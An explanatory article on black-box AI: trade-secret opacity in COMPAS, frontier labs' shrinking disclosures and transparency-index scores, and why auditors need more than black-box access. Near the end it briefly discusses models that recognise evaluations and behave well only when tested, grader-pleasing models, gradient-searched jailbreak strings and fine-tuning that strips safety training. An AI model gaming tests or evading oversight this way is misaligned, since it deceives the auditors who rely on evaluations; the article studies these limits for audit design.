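# Secrecy at frontier AI companies and the problem of auditing their models

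## Two reasons an AI system can be a black box

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe, but not the process that links them. Much of modern artificial intelligence (AI) fits this description. A borrower learns her credit score without learning how it was calculated, and a chatbot user sees an answer without seeing how the program produced it. An AI system can be a black box because its owner keeps its workings secret or because nobody, including the owner, understands them in detail. For years, scholars of accountability in lending, search and the courts wrote mostly about secrecy, while AI safety researchers, who ask whether very capable systems will do what people want, wrote mostly about the limits of anyone's understanding. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models of their time, now face both criticisms.

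### Some basic terms

A model is a program that turns an input into an output by arithmetic, and its weights are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. The Appeal's *Risk assessment explained*, a guide to the scores that American courts use, describes how a simple model gets its weights. The developer starts with training data, similar to a large spreadsheet. Each row lists a person's age, their number of prior arrests, and whether police arrested them again within, say, two years. Training sets the weights so that the model's predictions fit the known outcomes. With only two inputs, anyone can interpret the weights. For example, a large positive weight on prior arrests means that more arrests raise the score.

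The large language models behind chatbots also learn their weights from data, but on a vastly greater scale. Their training data includes much of the text on the public internet, and they have billions of weights, hardly any of which means anything on its own. Anyone who has the file of weights can run, study and alter the model. Some developers let anyone download this file, which makes their models open-weight. Closed models stay on the developer's servers, and customers use them through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive a reply. Many recent models also write out their reasoning before the answer, in a chain of thought that the developer may show, summarise or hide.

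An audit is an examination of a system, usually by someone independent of its maker, to check claims about it or find faults. How much an auditor can establish depends on the access the developer grants, which can range from sending questions through an API to inspecting the weights and the company's records.

### Burrell's three forms of opacity

Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguished three forms of opacity in systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters, fraud detection and credit scoring. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or a state. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code and would not understand a system better if its code were published. The third arises from the way machine learning works and the scale at which it has to run to be useful. Burrell separated them because a remedy for one may do nothing for another,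 so anyone trying to prevent harm needs to know which is present.

*What's happening inside the black box?* (2016), a Philosophical Disquisitions blog post on Burrell's article, explains that owners keep their methods secret because rivals could copy them and the people they rank could game them. Google guards the details of its search ranking for both reasons. Because this secrecy is deliberate, people can undo it, either by changing the laws that protect secrets or by appointing auditors to inspect systems in the public interest, much as regulators do with medicines. Powerful interests would resist, but such changes are feasible. Better schooling reduces technical illiteracy, as do journalists who can explain the technology in plain language.

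Law and education do little to reduce intrinsic opacity, which comes from machine learning itself. A learning algorithm may process billions of examples with thousands of properties, changing its own rules as it goes, and the resulting rules may not match any reason a person would give. The only remedy proposed in the post is to redesign the system to avoid such mechanisms, which is difficult once they are widely used.

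Technical illiteracy is the smallest of an auditor's problems, since a court or a regulator can hire someone who reads code. But hiring an expert does not give an auditor access to trade secrets, or explain a network that its own engineers cannot explain. In a passage that the website DataEthics reprints, Burrell called for a mixture, varying by application, of regulation, audits, more transparent alternatives and education.

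### Secrecy as the main obstacle

Accountability scholars directed most of their criticism at secrecy. In *The Black Box Society*, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale (2015) examined the companies that rate people's reputations, rank search results and run financial markets. He wrote that a bad credit score may cost a borrower hundreds of thousands of dollars, but that the borrower will never understand exactly how it was calculated.

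Pasquale defined opacity as "remediable incomprehensibility", or incomprehensibility that can be fixed. Alan Greenspan, the former head of the US central bank, had called the forces that drive markets "unredeemably opaque", as if nothing could make them clearer. Pasquale suspected that businesses often made themselves hard to understand. They kept information from outsiders with locks, passwords, duties of confidentiality and trade secret law, and when an investigator got past those, they could hand over 30 million pages of documents to search. He thought complexity mattered less than secrecy at technology companies. Google's engineers at least work on a closed system, their company's own copy of the web. Outsiders fail to understand it mainly because technical and legal barriers keep them out, though its scale also makes it harder to understand.

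He did not think disclosure would be enough. Financiers had responded to transparency rules by making their transactions more complicated, and where that happened he wanted regulators to limit the complexity. But disclosure had to come first, because outsiders cannot correct bad data or a defective model if its owner hides it.

A Wisconsin judge cited scores from COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will commit further crimes, among the reasons for ruling out probation for Eric Loomis. Prosecutors had accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. A report given to the court before sentencing showed that he scored high on all three COMPAS scales. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, treats it as a trade secret and does not disclose how the tool weighs the factors behind its scores. Loomis argued that this left him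 unable to challenge the accuracy of information used to sentence him.

Justice Ann Walsh Bradley, writing for the state's supreme court in *State v. Loomis* (2016), rejected the argument. She reasoned that Loomis could verify the 21 questions and answers in his report, and that the sentencing judge had seen the same report. Judges could continue to consider COMPAS as long as the score did not decide the matter and every report carried written cautions. One caution had to state that the company had invoked its proprietary rights to withhold the weighting, which remained undisclosed. On the day of the ruling, the law professor Danielle Citron described the score as a "trade-secret protected black box" in *(Un)Fairness of Risk Scores in Criminal Sentencing*.

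What Northpointe withheld was fairly simple, at least on paper. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, reproduce the company's outline of the formula for violent reoffending, which with numbered weights looks like this:

score = −(w₁ × age) − (w₂ × age at first arrest) + (w₃ × history of violence) + (w₄ × vocation and education) + (w₅ × history of noncompliance)

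The last three inputs are subscores that Northpointe computes from its questionnaire. The company did not disclose the values of the weights or how it computes the subscores. Anyone who knew both could recompute a defendant's score.

Even this small secret caused problems for outside analysts. The news organisation ProPublica had studied scores from Broward County, Florida, and concluded that black defendants got higher scores even after allowing for age, sex and criminal history. Its analysis assumed that the score falls in a straight line as age rises, as the outline formula also implies. Rudin and colleagues tested that assumption without the weights. They plotted scores against age and looked at the lowest score for each age, which should belong to people with no criminal record to raise it. Under the published formula, these lowest scores should form a straight line. For the general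 reoffending score, they instead fell by about 0.056 points a year up to age 33 and by only 0.021 a year after 50.

The team subtracted this curve from the score and tried to predict the remainder. Adding a defendant's race barely improved the predictions, reducing the typical error of their most accurate model from 0.520 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after allowing for age and criminal history.

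They present that conclusion as a hypothesis. Their data lacked the questionnaire items on work, education and drug use, some of which could stand in for poverty or race. Only Northpointe could settle the question, by publishing its numbers.

The same article describes a case that weakens the Wisconsin court's reasoning that Loomis's ability to verify his inputs was a safeguard. Glenn Rodríguez found a mistake in his COMPAS inputs after the authorities denied him parole. He could not get the decision changed because, without access to the scoring method, he could not show that the mistake had affected his score.

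Secrecy did not make the predictions more accurate, either. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points to a model with three if-then rules that predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS does, using only age and the number of past crimes. Courts in several American states already use a transparent tool for decisions about release before trial. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *About the Public Safety Assessment* describes it as a free instrument with nine factors and a fixed, public point system. A defence lawyer can check the one-page key, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), and see that a pending charge counts towards all three of the outcomes the tool predicts. People still argue about whether such tools are fair, but they can argue about the actual rules. For scores of this kind, disclosing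 the rules nearly solves the black-box problem.

### What disclosure leaves unexplained

Rudin wrote that a black box may be proprietary or may be too complicated for any human to understand, and put deep learning, which uses large neural networks, mostly in the second group. Today's language models are neural networks, so disclosure would be only part of the remedy for them.

*Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, summarises what it calls one common view. Testing a system from outside gives some confidence in it, and a design that people can inspect allows further checks, but many of the most useful methods in AI are among the hardest to inspect. The post quotes a 1999 engineering text according to which looking at a neural network's weights "yields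 little explicit information to enlighten developers" about why it produced a given result. The developers have this difficulty even though they have every file, because nobody chose what each weight would do, as a person did in deciding that one of the numbers in COMPAS would multiply a history of violence. Training spreads a neural network's behaviour across all its weights together.

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, two early writers on AI risk, describes a hypothetical bank whose mortgage algorithm never sees an applicant's race, yet approvals of black applicants fall. When ten equally qualified people apply as a test, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. If the algorithm is a decision tree, a readable chain of yes-or-no questions, an auditor may discover that it penalises people who have lived in poor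 districts. If it is a complicated neural network, finding the reason may be nearly impossible.

They thought the difficulty went deeper for systems of broad ability. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, could not predict its moves, but they could be confident that it was steering towards winning positions because they had built it to do that. A general-purpose system will meet situations that no engineer listed in advance, so no one can check its behaviour in all of them. A check has to establish "what the system is trying to do" instead.

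The developer of a trained network cannot simply look up how it produces its outputs. Training rewards good outputs, and different internal processes can produce the same good outputs. A model that selects the answers most likely to be true and one that selects the answers its grader is most likely to approve might give the same outputs throughout training and different ones afterwards. A developer could publish the weights of either model without being able to interpret them.

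So whether an owner discloses a system and whether anyone understands it are separate questions, and real systems fill all four combinations.

| | Understood | Not understood |
|---|---|---|
| **Secret** | COMPAS: a weighted sum whose weights Northpointe withholds | GPT-4 (2023): OpenAI withheld the weights, the size and the training data, and could not fully explain the model's behaviour either |
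| **Disclosed** | Public Safety Assessment: nine factors and a public point system | OLMo (2024): the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, released the weights, training data and code of a language model that nobody can fully explain |

If OpenAI published everything it has on GPT-4, the model would join OLMo in the bottom right-hand cell, but it would still not be as interpretable as the Public Safety Assessment. The boundaries between the cells are not sharp. Many open-weight models come without their training data, and researchers can explain parts of what some networks do. The bend in the age curve suggests that even Northpointe's own description of COMPAS may be wrong. MIRI also asked whether logical systems are still more transparent when they have 100,000 rules.

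### Why early safety arguments ignored secrecy

MIRI's post does not mention corporate secrecy, and the bank in the mortgage example never claims a trade secret, though Northpointe's conduct suggests that a real bank might well have done so. The omission makes sense because these writers were worried about systems that did not exist yet, so no company had one it could refuse to show. Pasquale, by contrast, was writing about scores that already decided who got a loan. Their argument about future systems also applied in full to an honest developer who had complete access to its own system and wanted to know whether it was safe. If that developer could not tell, letting more people look would not obviously help. MIRI therefore proposed putting more effort into transparent methods and into techniques for making opaque ones easier to read.

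Secrecy could become a safety problem only after companies had built systems capable enough to worry about and had closed them off, leaving everyone else to rely on the developer's reports of tests they could not repeat. The withheld material also had to be useful to an auditor. Model weights are unreadable numbers, of little use until researchers have methods for interpreting parts of them or for retraining the model to find out what it can do. Training data and internal test results are useful sooner, since they are evidence about a model even when researchers can't interpret its internals. A chain of thought is easier still to use because it is ordinary text. It may be an unreliable guide to how the model reached its answer, but an auditor can read it unless the developer withholds it, as Northpointe withheld its weights.

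## What frontier developers stopped publishing

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit lab that meant to share its work. Elon Musk, a co-founder, has said he chose the name because he wanted the lab to be transparent and publish all its research (Kahn, *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*, 2023). Over the following decade, the company withheld first a model's weights, then details of how it made a model, then a model's reasoning, and in some cases the model itself. Other developers also began to withhold more, but OpenAI's releases show the sequence most clearly.

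### From delayed weights to unreleased models

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several convincing paragraphs. It published a paper and the smallest of four versions, but held back the largest, which had 1.5 billion weights, because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. Larger versions followed one at a time, and the largest came out only nine months after the announcement, in November. OpenAI never released the training text, but researchers have used GPT-2's weights ever since to study how language models work inside.

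OpenAI never released the weights of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. Its May 2020 paper still gave the model's size, 175 billion weights, and listed the five datasets in the training mix with the share of each. But from June, customers could use the model only through an API. Outside researchers knew roughly what had gone into GPT-3 but could not inspect its internals. OpenAI switched off the original GPT-3 models in January 2024, so outside researchers can no longer repeat their experiments on them.

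OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 without publishing the facts it had given in the GPT-3 paper. The 98-page *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives no details of the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), dataset or training method. OpenAI gave competition and safety as its reasons, and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Kahn that competition was the main one. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the series, still credits the report with useful information on the model's capabilities, limitations and safety work.

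A graph in the GPT-4 Technical Report shows that OpenAI accurately predicted the model's final error rate on a body of text by extrapolating from much smaller models. The graph plots error against training compute, but it gives each model's compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can't tell how much compute was used to train GPT-4.

The missing training dataset matters more to an auditor. OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench, a public collection of test questions, had accidentally ended up in GPT-4's training data, and it left BIG-bench out of the published results. A model that has seen the questions in training may remember the answers, so its score would be a poor measure of its ability. Only OpenAI had the data needed to look for this problem, so everyone else had to trust that its other checks had been thorough. The company did say it was committed to independent auditing and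 would give more technical details to some third parties, who would advise it on whether to publish more.

In September 2024 OpenAI began to withhold part of what its models wrote. ChatGPT users saw only a summary of the o1 model's chain of thought, and API customers did not see it at all, although they paid for its tokens. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that this secrecy was not technically necessary by releasing R1, a comparable reasoning model, with open weights and a fully visible chain of thought.

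The most complete form of closure is to keep a model in-house. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and said it would not release anything that good at mathematics for several months. In November 2026 OpenAI restricted a cybersecurity model to vetted users, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026). An outside researcher who hasn't been vetted cannot query such a model at all. Outsiders may not even know that a model kept entirely in-house exists until the developer mentions it.

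### Scoring what companies disclose

In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani cited OpenAI's silence over GPT-4 as one example of the industry becoming less transparent. A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses, and the index measures how much the makers of these models tell the public. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton, MIT and elsewhere have published it three times, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025.

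Each company gets one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators it satisfies. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 34 "upstream" indicators, which cover the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its size, its abilities and the tests of its risks. The remaining 36 are "downstream" and cover what happens after release, from rules on acceptable use to the number of users.

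Companies earn points only for specific disclosures. A vague list of things a model could do used to be enough for a point, but a company now has to list the abilities it deliberately trained for. Two researchers scored every indicator independently, agreed on 89.4% of their 1,300 decisions, and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could contest their provisional scores or publish more information, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

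The average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The table gives each year's scores for the 13 companies in the 2025 edition, with a dash where the team did not score a company.

| Company | Model scored in 2025 | Weights | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Closed | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open | 25 | 75 | 66 |
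| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Closed | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | Open | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | – | – | 26 |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | Closed | – | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | V7 | Closed | – | – | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | – | – | 14 |

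IBM's score of 95 is the highest in the index's history. IBM was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it, and it also gave a price for its model, about $10 million. The three leaders sell mainly to other businesses, which have reasons to ask what is in a model before they build on it. The range from 14 to 95 suggests that companies have considerable choice about what they disclose, though IBM's small model faces less competition than frontier models do.

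Companies disclose least about training data, training compute, how people use their models, and how those models affect society. On the basic properties of the training data, such as its size and its mix of languages and subjects, they earned 15% of the available points on average, and eight of the 13 companies earned none. Copyright lawsuits give them a motive to withhold this information. They averaged 26% on compute, and the companies whose models probably used the most compute disclosed the least about it. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each scored at most three of the 34 upstream points, and Mistral and Midjourney scored zero.

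Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models could do, which also serve as advertising. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results alongside the model, and only IBM supplied the code and prompts needed to repeat those tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether other models had been trained on test material, as GPT-4 had been on parts of BIG-bench.

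Wan and colleagues separately analyzed the five companies they scored that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit with the stated purpose of advancing frontier AI safety: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Microsoft, also a member, declined to take part. All five came out near the middle, with scores between 31 and 46. They did worse than the other companies on upstream questions and slightly better on downstream ones, where written policies earn many of the points.

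The team's explanation is that a large company wants to avoid an embarrassing rank but gains little from a high one. It knew of no evidence that the forum coordinates what its members disclose, although Anthropic and OpenAI got the same score on 85 of the 100 indicators. The forum is devoted to safety, but its members were not unusually open about how they build their models.

### How much disclosure fell

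The fall from 58 to 40 exaggerates how much individual companies reduced disclosure. Nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, and their average fell from about 55 to 49. Much of the remaining fall comes from changes in the list of companies. The five that left after 2024 had averaged about 63, while the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged less than 22.

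Even the six-point drop comes from comparing answers to different questions. The 2025 edition has 55 entirely new indicators and 36 that the team derived from old ones by rewriting, splitting or merging them. Only nine are unchanged. The team made several indicators stricter, so a company that disclosed exactly as much as before could have lost points. It relaxed others, and on data, for example, it now asks only about a company's five largest sources of each kind.

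The earlier rise, from 37 to 58, is hard to interpret for a different reason. The questions stayed the same, but the researchers searched for public information themselves in 2023, whereas the companies filed their own reports in 2024. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024) found that these reports contained new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. This added to public knowledge, but the companies disclosed it because the researchers had asked them to. OpenAI, which was assessed on GPT-4 in both years, gained one point.

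Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that 30% of the companies contacted in 2025 agreed to submit their own transparency reports, down from 74% in 2024. The researchers compiled the other reports from public sources, and those companies scored about half as much on average. Some of that gap may reflect the method, since a company that writes its own report can disclose facts that researchers could not find in public sources. Anthropic and Mistral submitted reports in 2024 but not in 2025, which probably accounts for part of the decline in their scores.

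Some companies withheld specific facts in 2025 that they had disclosed in 2024. These cases are better evidence of closure because they don't depend on how an indicator is worded, and they show the same trend as the averages. AI21 Labs had reported training its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), along with the compute, energy and carbon emissions involved, but it gave none of these figures for its next model. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as the supplier of its computing power. Meta had disclosed the type and number of its chips for Llama 2, but it disclosed only the type for Llama 4 and published no technical report for that model.

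The latest edition of the index is from December 2025, so it doesn't cover 2026 models. It also scores each company on a released flagship model, so a developer could keep its most capable system in-house without losing points.

### Open weights with undisclosed data

Releasing a model's weights lets anyone examine the model, but it doesn't necessarily make the company transparent. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) distinguishes this kind of openness from transparency, which means telling the public a significant amount about the company's practices. Writer, for example, scored 72 for transparency although it keeps its weights closed.

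The five companies with open flagship models averaged 50 in 2025, against 35 for the eight with closed ones, but only because of IBM and AI21 Labs. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged 30, and their open models are far more influential.

Their results on training data are nearly identical. Each earned one of the five points for data properties, for stating how much data it had used. None gave the mix of languages or subjects, let outsiders see the data, or described it well enough for anyone to rebuild it. They earned 75% of the points for facts about the model, such as its size and architecture, while Amazon, Google and OpenAI earned none. So someone who downloads Llama 4 knows a lot about the model but very little about its training data. The European Open Source AI Index, which grades models by degrees of openness, observes that very little of Llama is open apart from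 the weights, which it calls "the most inscrutable component".

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) gives more recent figures for open models. It scores the documentation for 41 models or groups of models released up to August 2026 on 24 of the 2025 index's indicators, all of them about pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. ChatGPT scored the documentation first, and both researchers then checked every score. The 27 entries that came with weights but little else averaged 5.2 points out of 24. The 14 that also came with substantial training code and data averaged 16.1, though part of that gap follows from how the researchers defined the two groups.

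They also followed ten families of models from one release to the next:

| Family | Scores out of 24, from oldest to newest release |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6, 6, 6, 5, 4, 3 |
| Llama (Meta) | 10, 6, 8 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 5, 3, 3, 5 |

Across all ten families, scores fell in 11 steps, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. Meta's first Llama paper named its data sources and the share of each, but no later Llama report in the study has an equivalent list. Islam and Zaman gave no credit for an earlier description unless the later documents said it still applied, so a lost point does not prove that a company withdrew anything. The effect on someone studying the new model is much the same, though, because a description of the old model's data may no longer be true.

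Scores also depend heavily on the questions. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, rated the documentation of 39 models on 21 questions based on the European Union's AI Act. The average was 27 out of 42. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models and several versions of Llama and Google's Gemma got 31. Apertus 70B, a Swiss model designed with the Act in mind, got 38. On this measure the big companies' open models look reasonably well documented, but they do badly on questions about where the data came from and what was in it.

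By late 2026, some of the most capable models in the world were open. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September closed models held the top four places on one widely used ranking and open models held the next four. The best open models included K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and a major American lab had returned to releasing open weights over the summer. In August, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, were open.

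Mozilla also checked sixteen notable open releases against the AI standard of the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software. The standard requires the training code and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a similar system. None of the sixteen supplied that information about the data. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* argues that people need more than the weights to study or modify a system.

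Published weights let outsiders study and alter a model. But if K3 does well on a test, outsiders cannot search its training data to check whether it included the questions, as they can with OLMo, whose makers published the data.

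## The argument that auditors need more than a model's answers

An auditor of a closed model can usually only send it prompts and read the replies. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this is not enough. They reviewed research on testing AI systems and concluded that auditors can examine a system much more thoroughly if they can also study its internals and the developer's records. The article reports no new experiments, so its case depends on the studies it cites.

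Most of the 21 authors were at universities, including MIT, Harvard, Stanford and Cambridge. Others worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy institute, and at Apollo Research, which tests frontier models for safety problems. They presented the article at FAccT, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, where researchers had long discussed bias in tools such as face recognition. Apollo Research's *All Science Papers* explains that Apollo took part because methods that look inside a model give greater confidence in claims that it is safe.

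### Levels of access

Black-box access lets an auditor design inputs, send them to the system and study the outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought. Grey-box access adds limited information from inside the system. A common example is the probability the model assigned to each possible next word.

White-box access lets an auditor inspect everything inside the model, including its weights and its activations, which are the numbers the network computes between a particular input and its output. The auditor can also obtain gradients, which measure how much a result would change if one of the network's numbers changed slightly, and can fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on new examples. A developer can allow nearly all of this without handing over the weights by letting auditors run their analyses on the developer's servers, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box"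 access.

They also introduced the term outside-the-box access, meaning access to information about how the developer built the system and how people use it, including training data, source code, documentation and the results of the developer's own tests. The table summarizes which tests they say each level permits. Its grey-box column assumes that the auditor gets only output probabilities.

| Kind of test | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
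|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running test questions and hand-written attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Searching for attacks with output probabilities | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Searching for attacks with gradients | No | No | Yes | No |
| Interpreting or altering activations | No | No | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning the model | No | No | Yes | No |
| Checking data, code and development methods | No | No | No | Yes |

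Outside-the-box access is separate from the other three, since an auditor could read every document a company holds without ever querying the model. Other writers define the categories differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning on an auditor's own data as grey-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes source code in white-box access but notes that training data typically falls outside it. A company that announces "white-box access" therefore has to specify what the auditors received.

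### Five limits of black-box audits

Casper and colleagues first argue that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of a model's possible inputs. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁹⁴ different 20-word prompts, though most are gibberish. Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, so ordinary test sets tend to miss jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safety training) and backdoors (hidden triggers planted in the model).

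Black-box access also prevents auditors from studying a system's parts separately. A chatbot may combine a language model with filters that screen the user's prompt and the model's reply. If the chatbot refuses a request for a nerve-agent recipe, the auditor can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or a filter. The difference matters if someone later finds a way round the filter. This limit is easier to remove than the others, because a developer can switch off the filters for auditors while still showing them only outputs.

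Black-box results can mislead, too, because they depend on the inputs the auditor chose. A system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased. A developer who knows the test can also adjust the system's outputs on the test cases without fixing the flaw.

Test questions can also end up in the training data by accident, as parts of BIG-bench did with GPT-4. Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, considered an evaluator who sees only a model's outputs on a test set that the model may have trained on. Such an evaluator can measure the model's performance only when nearly all the inputs the model will receive come from a small set. A telephone menu might meet that condition, but a general-purpose chatbot does not.

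Auditors who see only a model's answers also have trouble finding out why it gave them. They can change one detail of a loan application and see whether the decision changes, but such methods often fail to identify what caused the decision. A language model's own explanations are no more reliable, since they tend not to match the process that produced the answer. A company could also exploit explanation methods to make a harmful decision look reasonable.

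The last complaint is that black-box tests do little to help developers fix a model. Developers can train the model on the examples it got wrong, but that may leave the cause in place. In several experiments that Casper and colleagues cite, fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples undid almost all of a language model's safety training. This limit matters less for an outside audit than the other four, because the developer has white-box access to its own model and can investigate a fault that an auditor found with black-box tests.

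### What 10,000 clean tests establish

A short calculation shows how much the number of possible inputs matters. Suppose that a model fails on a fraction p of its uses, and that an auditor runs n independent tests. The chance that every test comes back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

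The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 3/10,000, or 300 failures in a million uses. The shortcut is very accurate at this scale. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses the exact formula and finds that an evaluator needs 2,995 clean trials to bring the bound below one in a thousand. The shortcut gives 3,000. Drug safety specialists use the same rule when a trial finds no cases of a particular side effect, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

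The model may fail less often than the bound, or never. But a model that failed 300 times in a million would still pass all 10,000 tests about 5% of the time, and one that failed 100 times in a million would pass them about 37% of the time. If either model passed every test, the auditor could not distinguish it from one that never fails.

Whether 300 in a million is acceptable depends on the failure and on how many people use the model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. At a billion uses a day, the bound allows 300,000 failures. That might be tolerable for clumsy jokes, but not for usable instructions for a biological weapon. To lower the bound to one in a million, an auditor would need three million tests without a failure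 and a reliable way to grade them all.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses sample-size arithmetic both to defend and to criticise black-box tests. If a harm occurs in 1% of responses, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of missing it below 5%, and seven of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined are that large. If the harm occurs in 0.1% of responses, an auditor needs 2,995 prompts, but the largest of the eight sets has only 2,100. Existing tests are therefore adequate for common harms but much too small for rare ones. A single failure that testers can reproduce also shows that the model is capable of the harmful output, while clean results cannot settle whether it is.

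The 3/n rule also depends on assumptions that real tests often violate, such as that the tests are independent. Test writers often produce many variants of one prompt, and a model that handles one variant well will probably handle the others. Suppose the 10,000 prompts come in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family. The usual correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.9. The auditor effectively has about 5,300 independent tests, and the bound rises to roughly 570 failures in a million.

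Published results often lack the details needed for this correction. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, and Kaur notes that readers cannot recover the failure rate per response, which is what matters to users. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) describes an OpenAI result that came from repeated attempts at a single task. An auditor cannot put those attempts into the formula as if they were separate tests.

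The rule also assumes that test inputs resemble real use. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests included very little snow and whose owner lives where it snows constantly. Suppose a model always fails on one kind of input, which makes up one in 100,000 test prompts. There is a 90% chance that 10,000 tests will include no such inputs. If such inputs make up a tenth of real use, the model will fail 100,000 times in a million, although the auditor calculated an upper bound of 300.

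Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The harmful prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries, by a measure of shared vocabulary. This may not be a fault, because the prompts were meant to resemble attacks, not ordinary conversation. It is hard to check whether they do without a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knew of none.

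Finally, the calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way when it is being tested as when it is not. A model that recognises tests and behaves well only during them could pass 10,000 tests or ten million. Srivastava cites research in which models told evaluation apart from deployment. Evaluators can look for signs of this in a model's actions and chain of thought, but the UK government's AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. If the assumption fails, more tests of the same kind do not help, and the auditor needs a different kind of evidence.

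### What access to the internals adds

Output probabilities already give an auditor more than a count of passes and failures. A model may refuse 100 requests for instructions for making a poison gas even though one of them had a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a useful answer. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, measured these small probabilities and found that the highest ones grew in a regular way as they added queries. They extended this trend from 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure.

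An auditor with black-box access could estimate the same probabilities by sending each prompt thousands of times, but at much greater expense. The method still depends on test queries resembling real ones.

Gradients make it easier to search for failures. An attacker who wants an image classifier to mistake a panda for a gibbon can use the gradient to work out how to change each pixel to make the mistake more likely. Without it, the attacker has to guess which changes to make or estimate the gradient from many queries. Text is harder, because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, but can still use gradients to find promising word swaps. These searches often produce strings that look like gibberish, which a human tester would be very unlikely to try.

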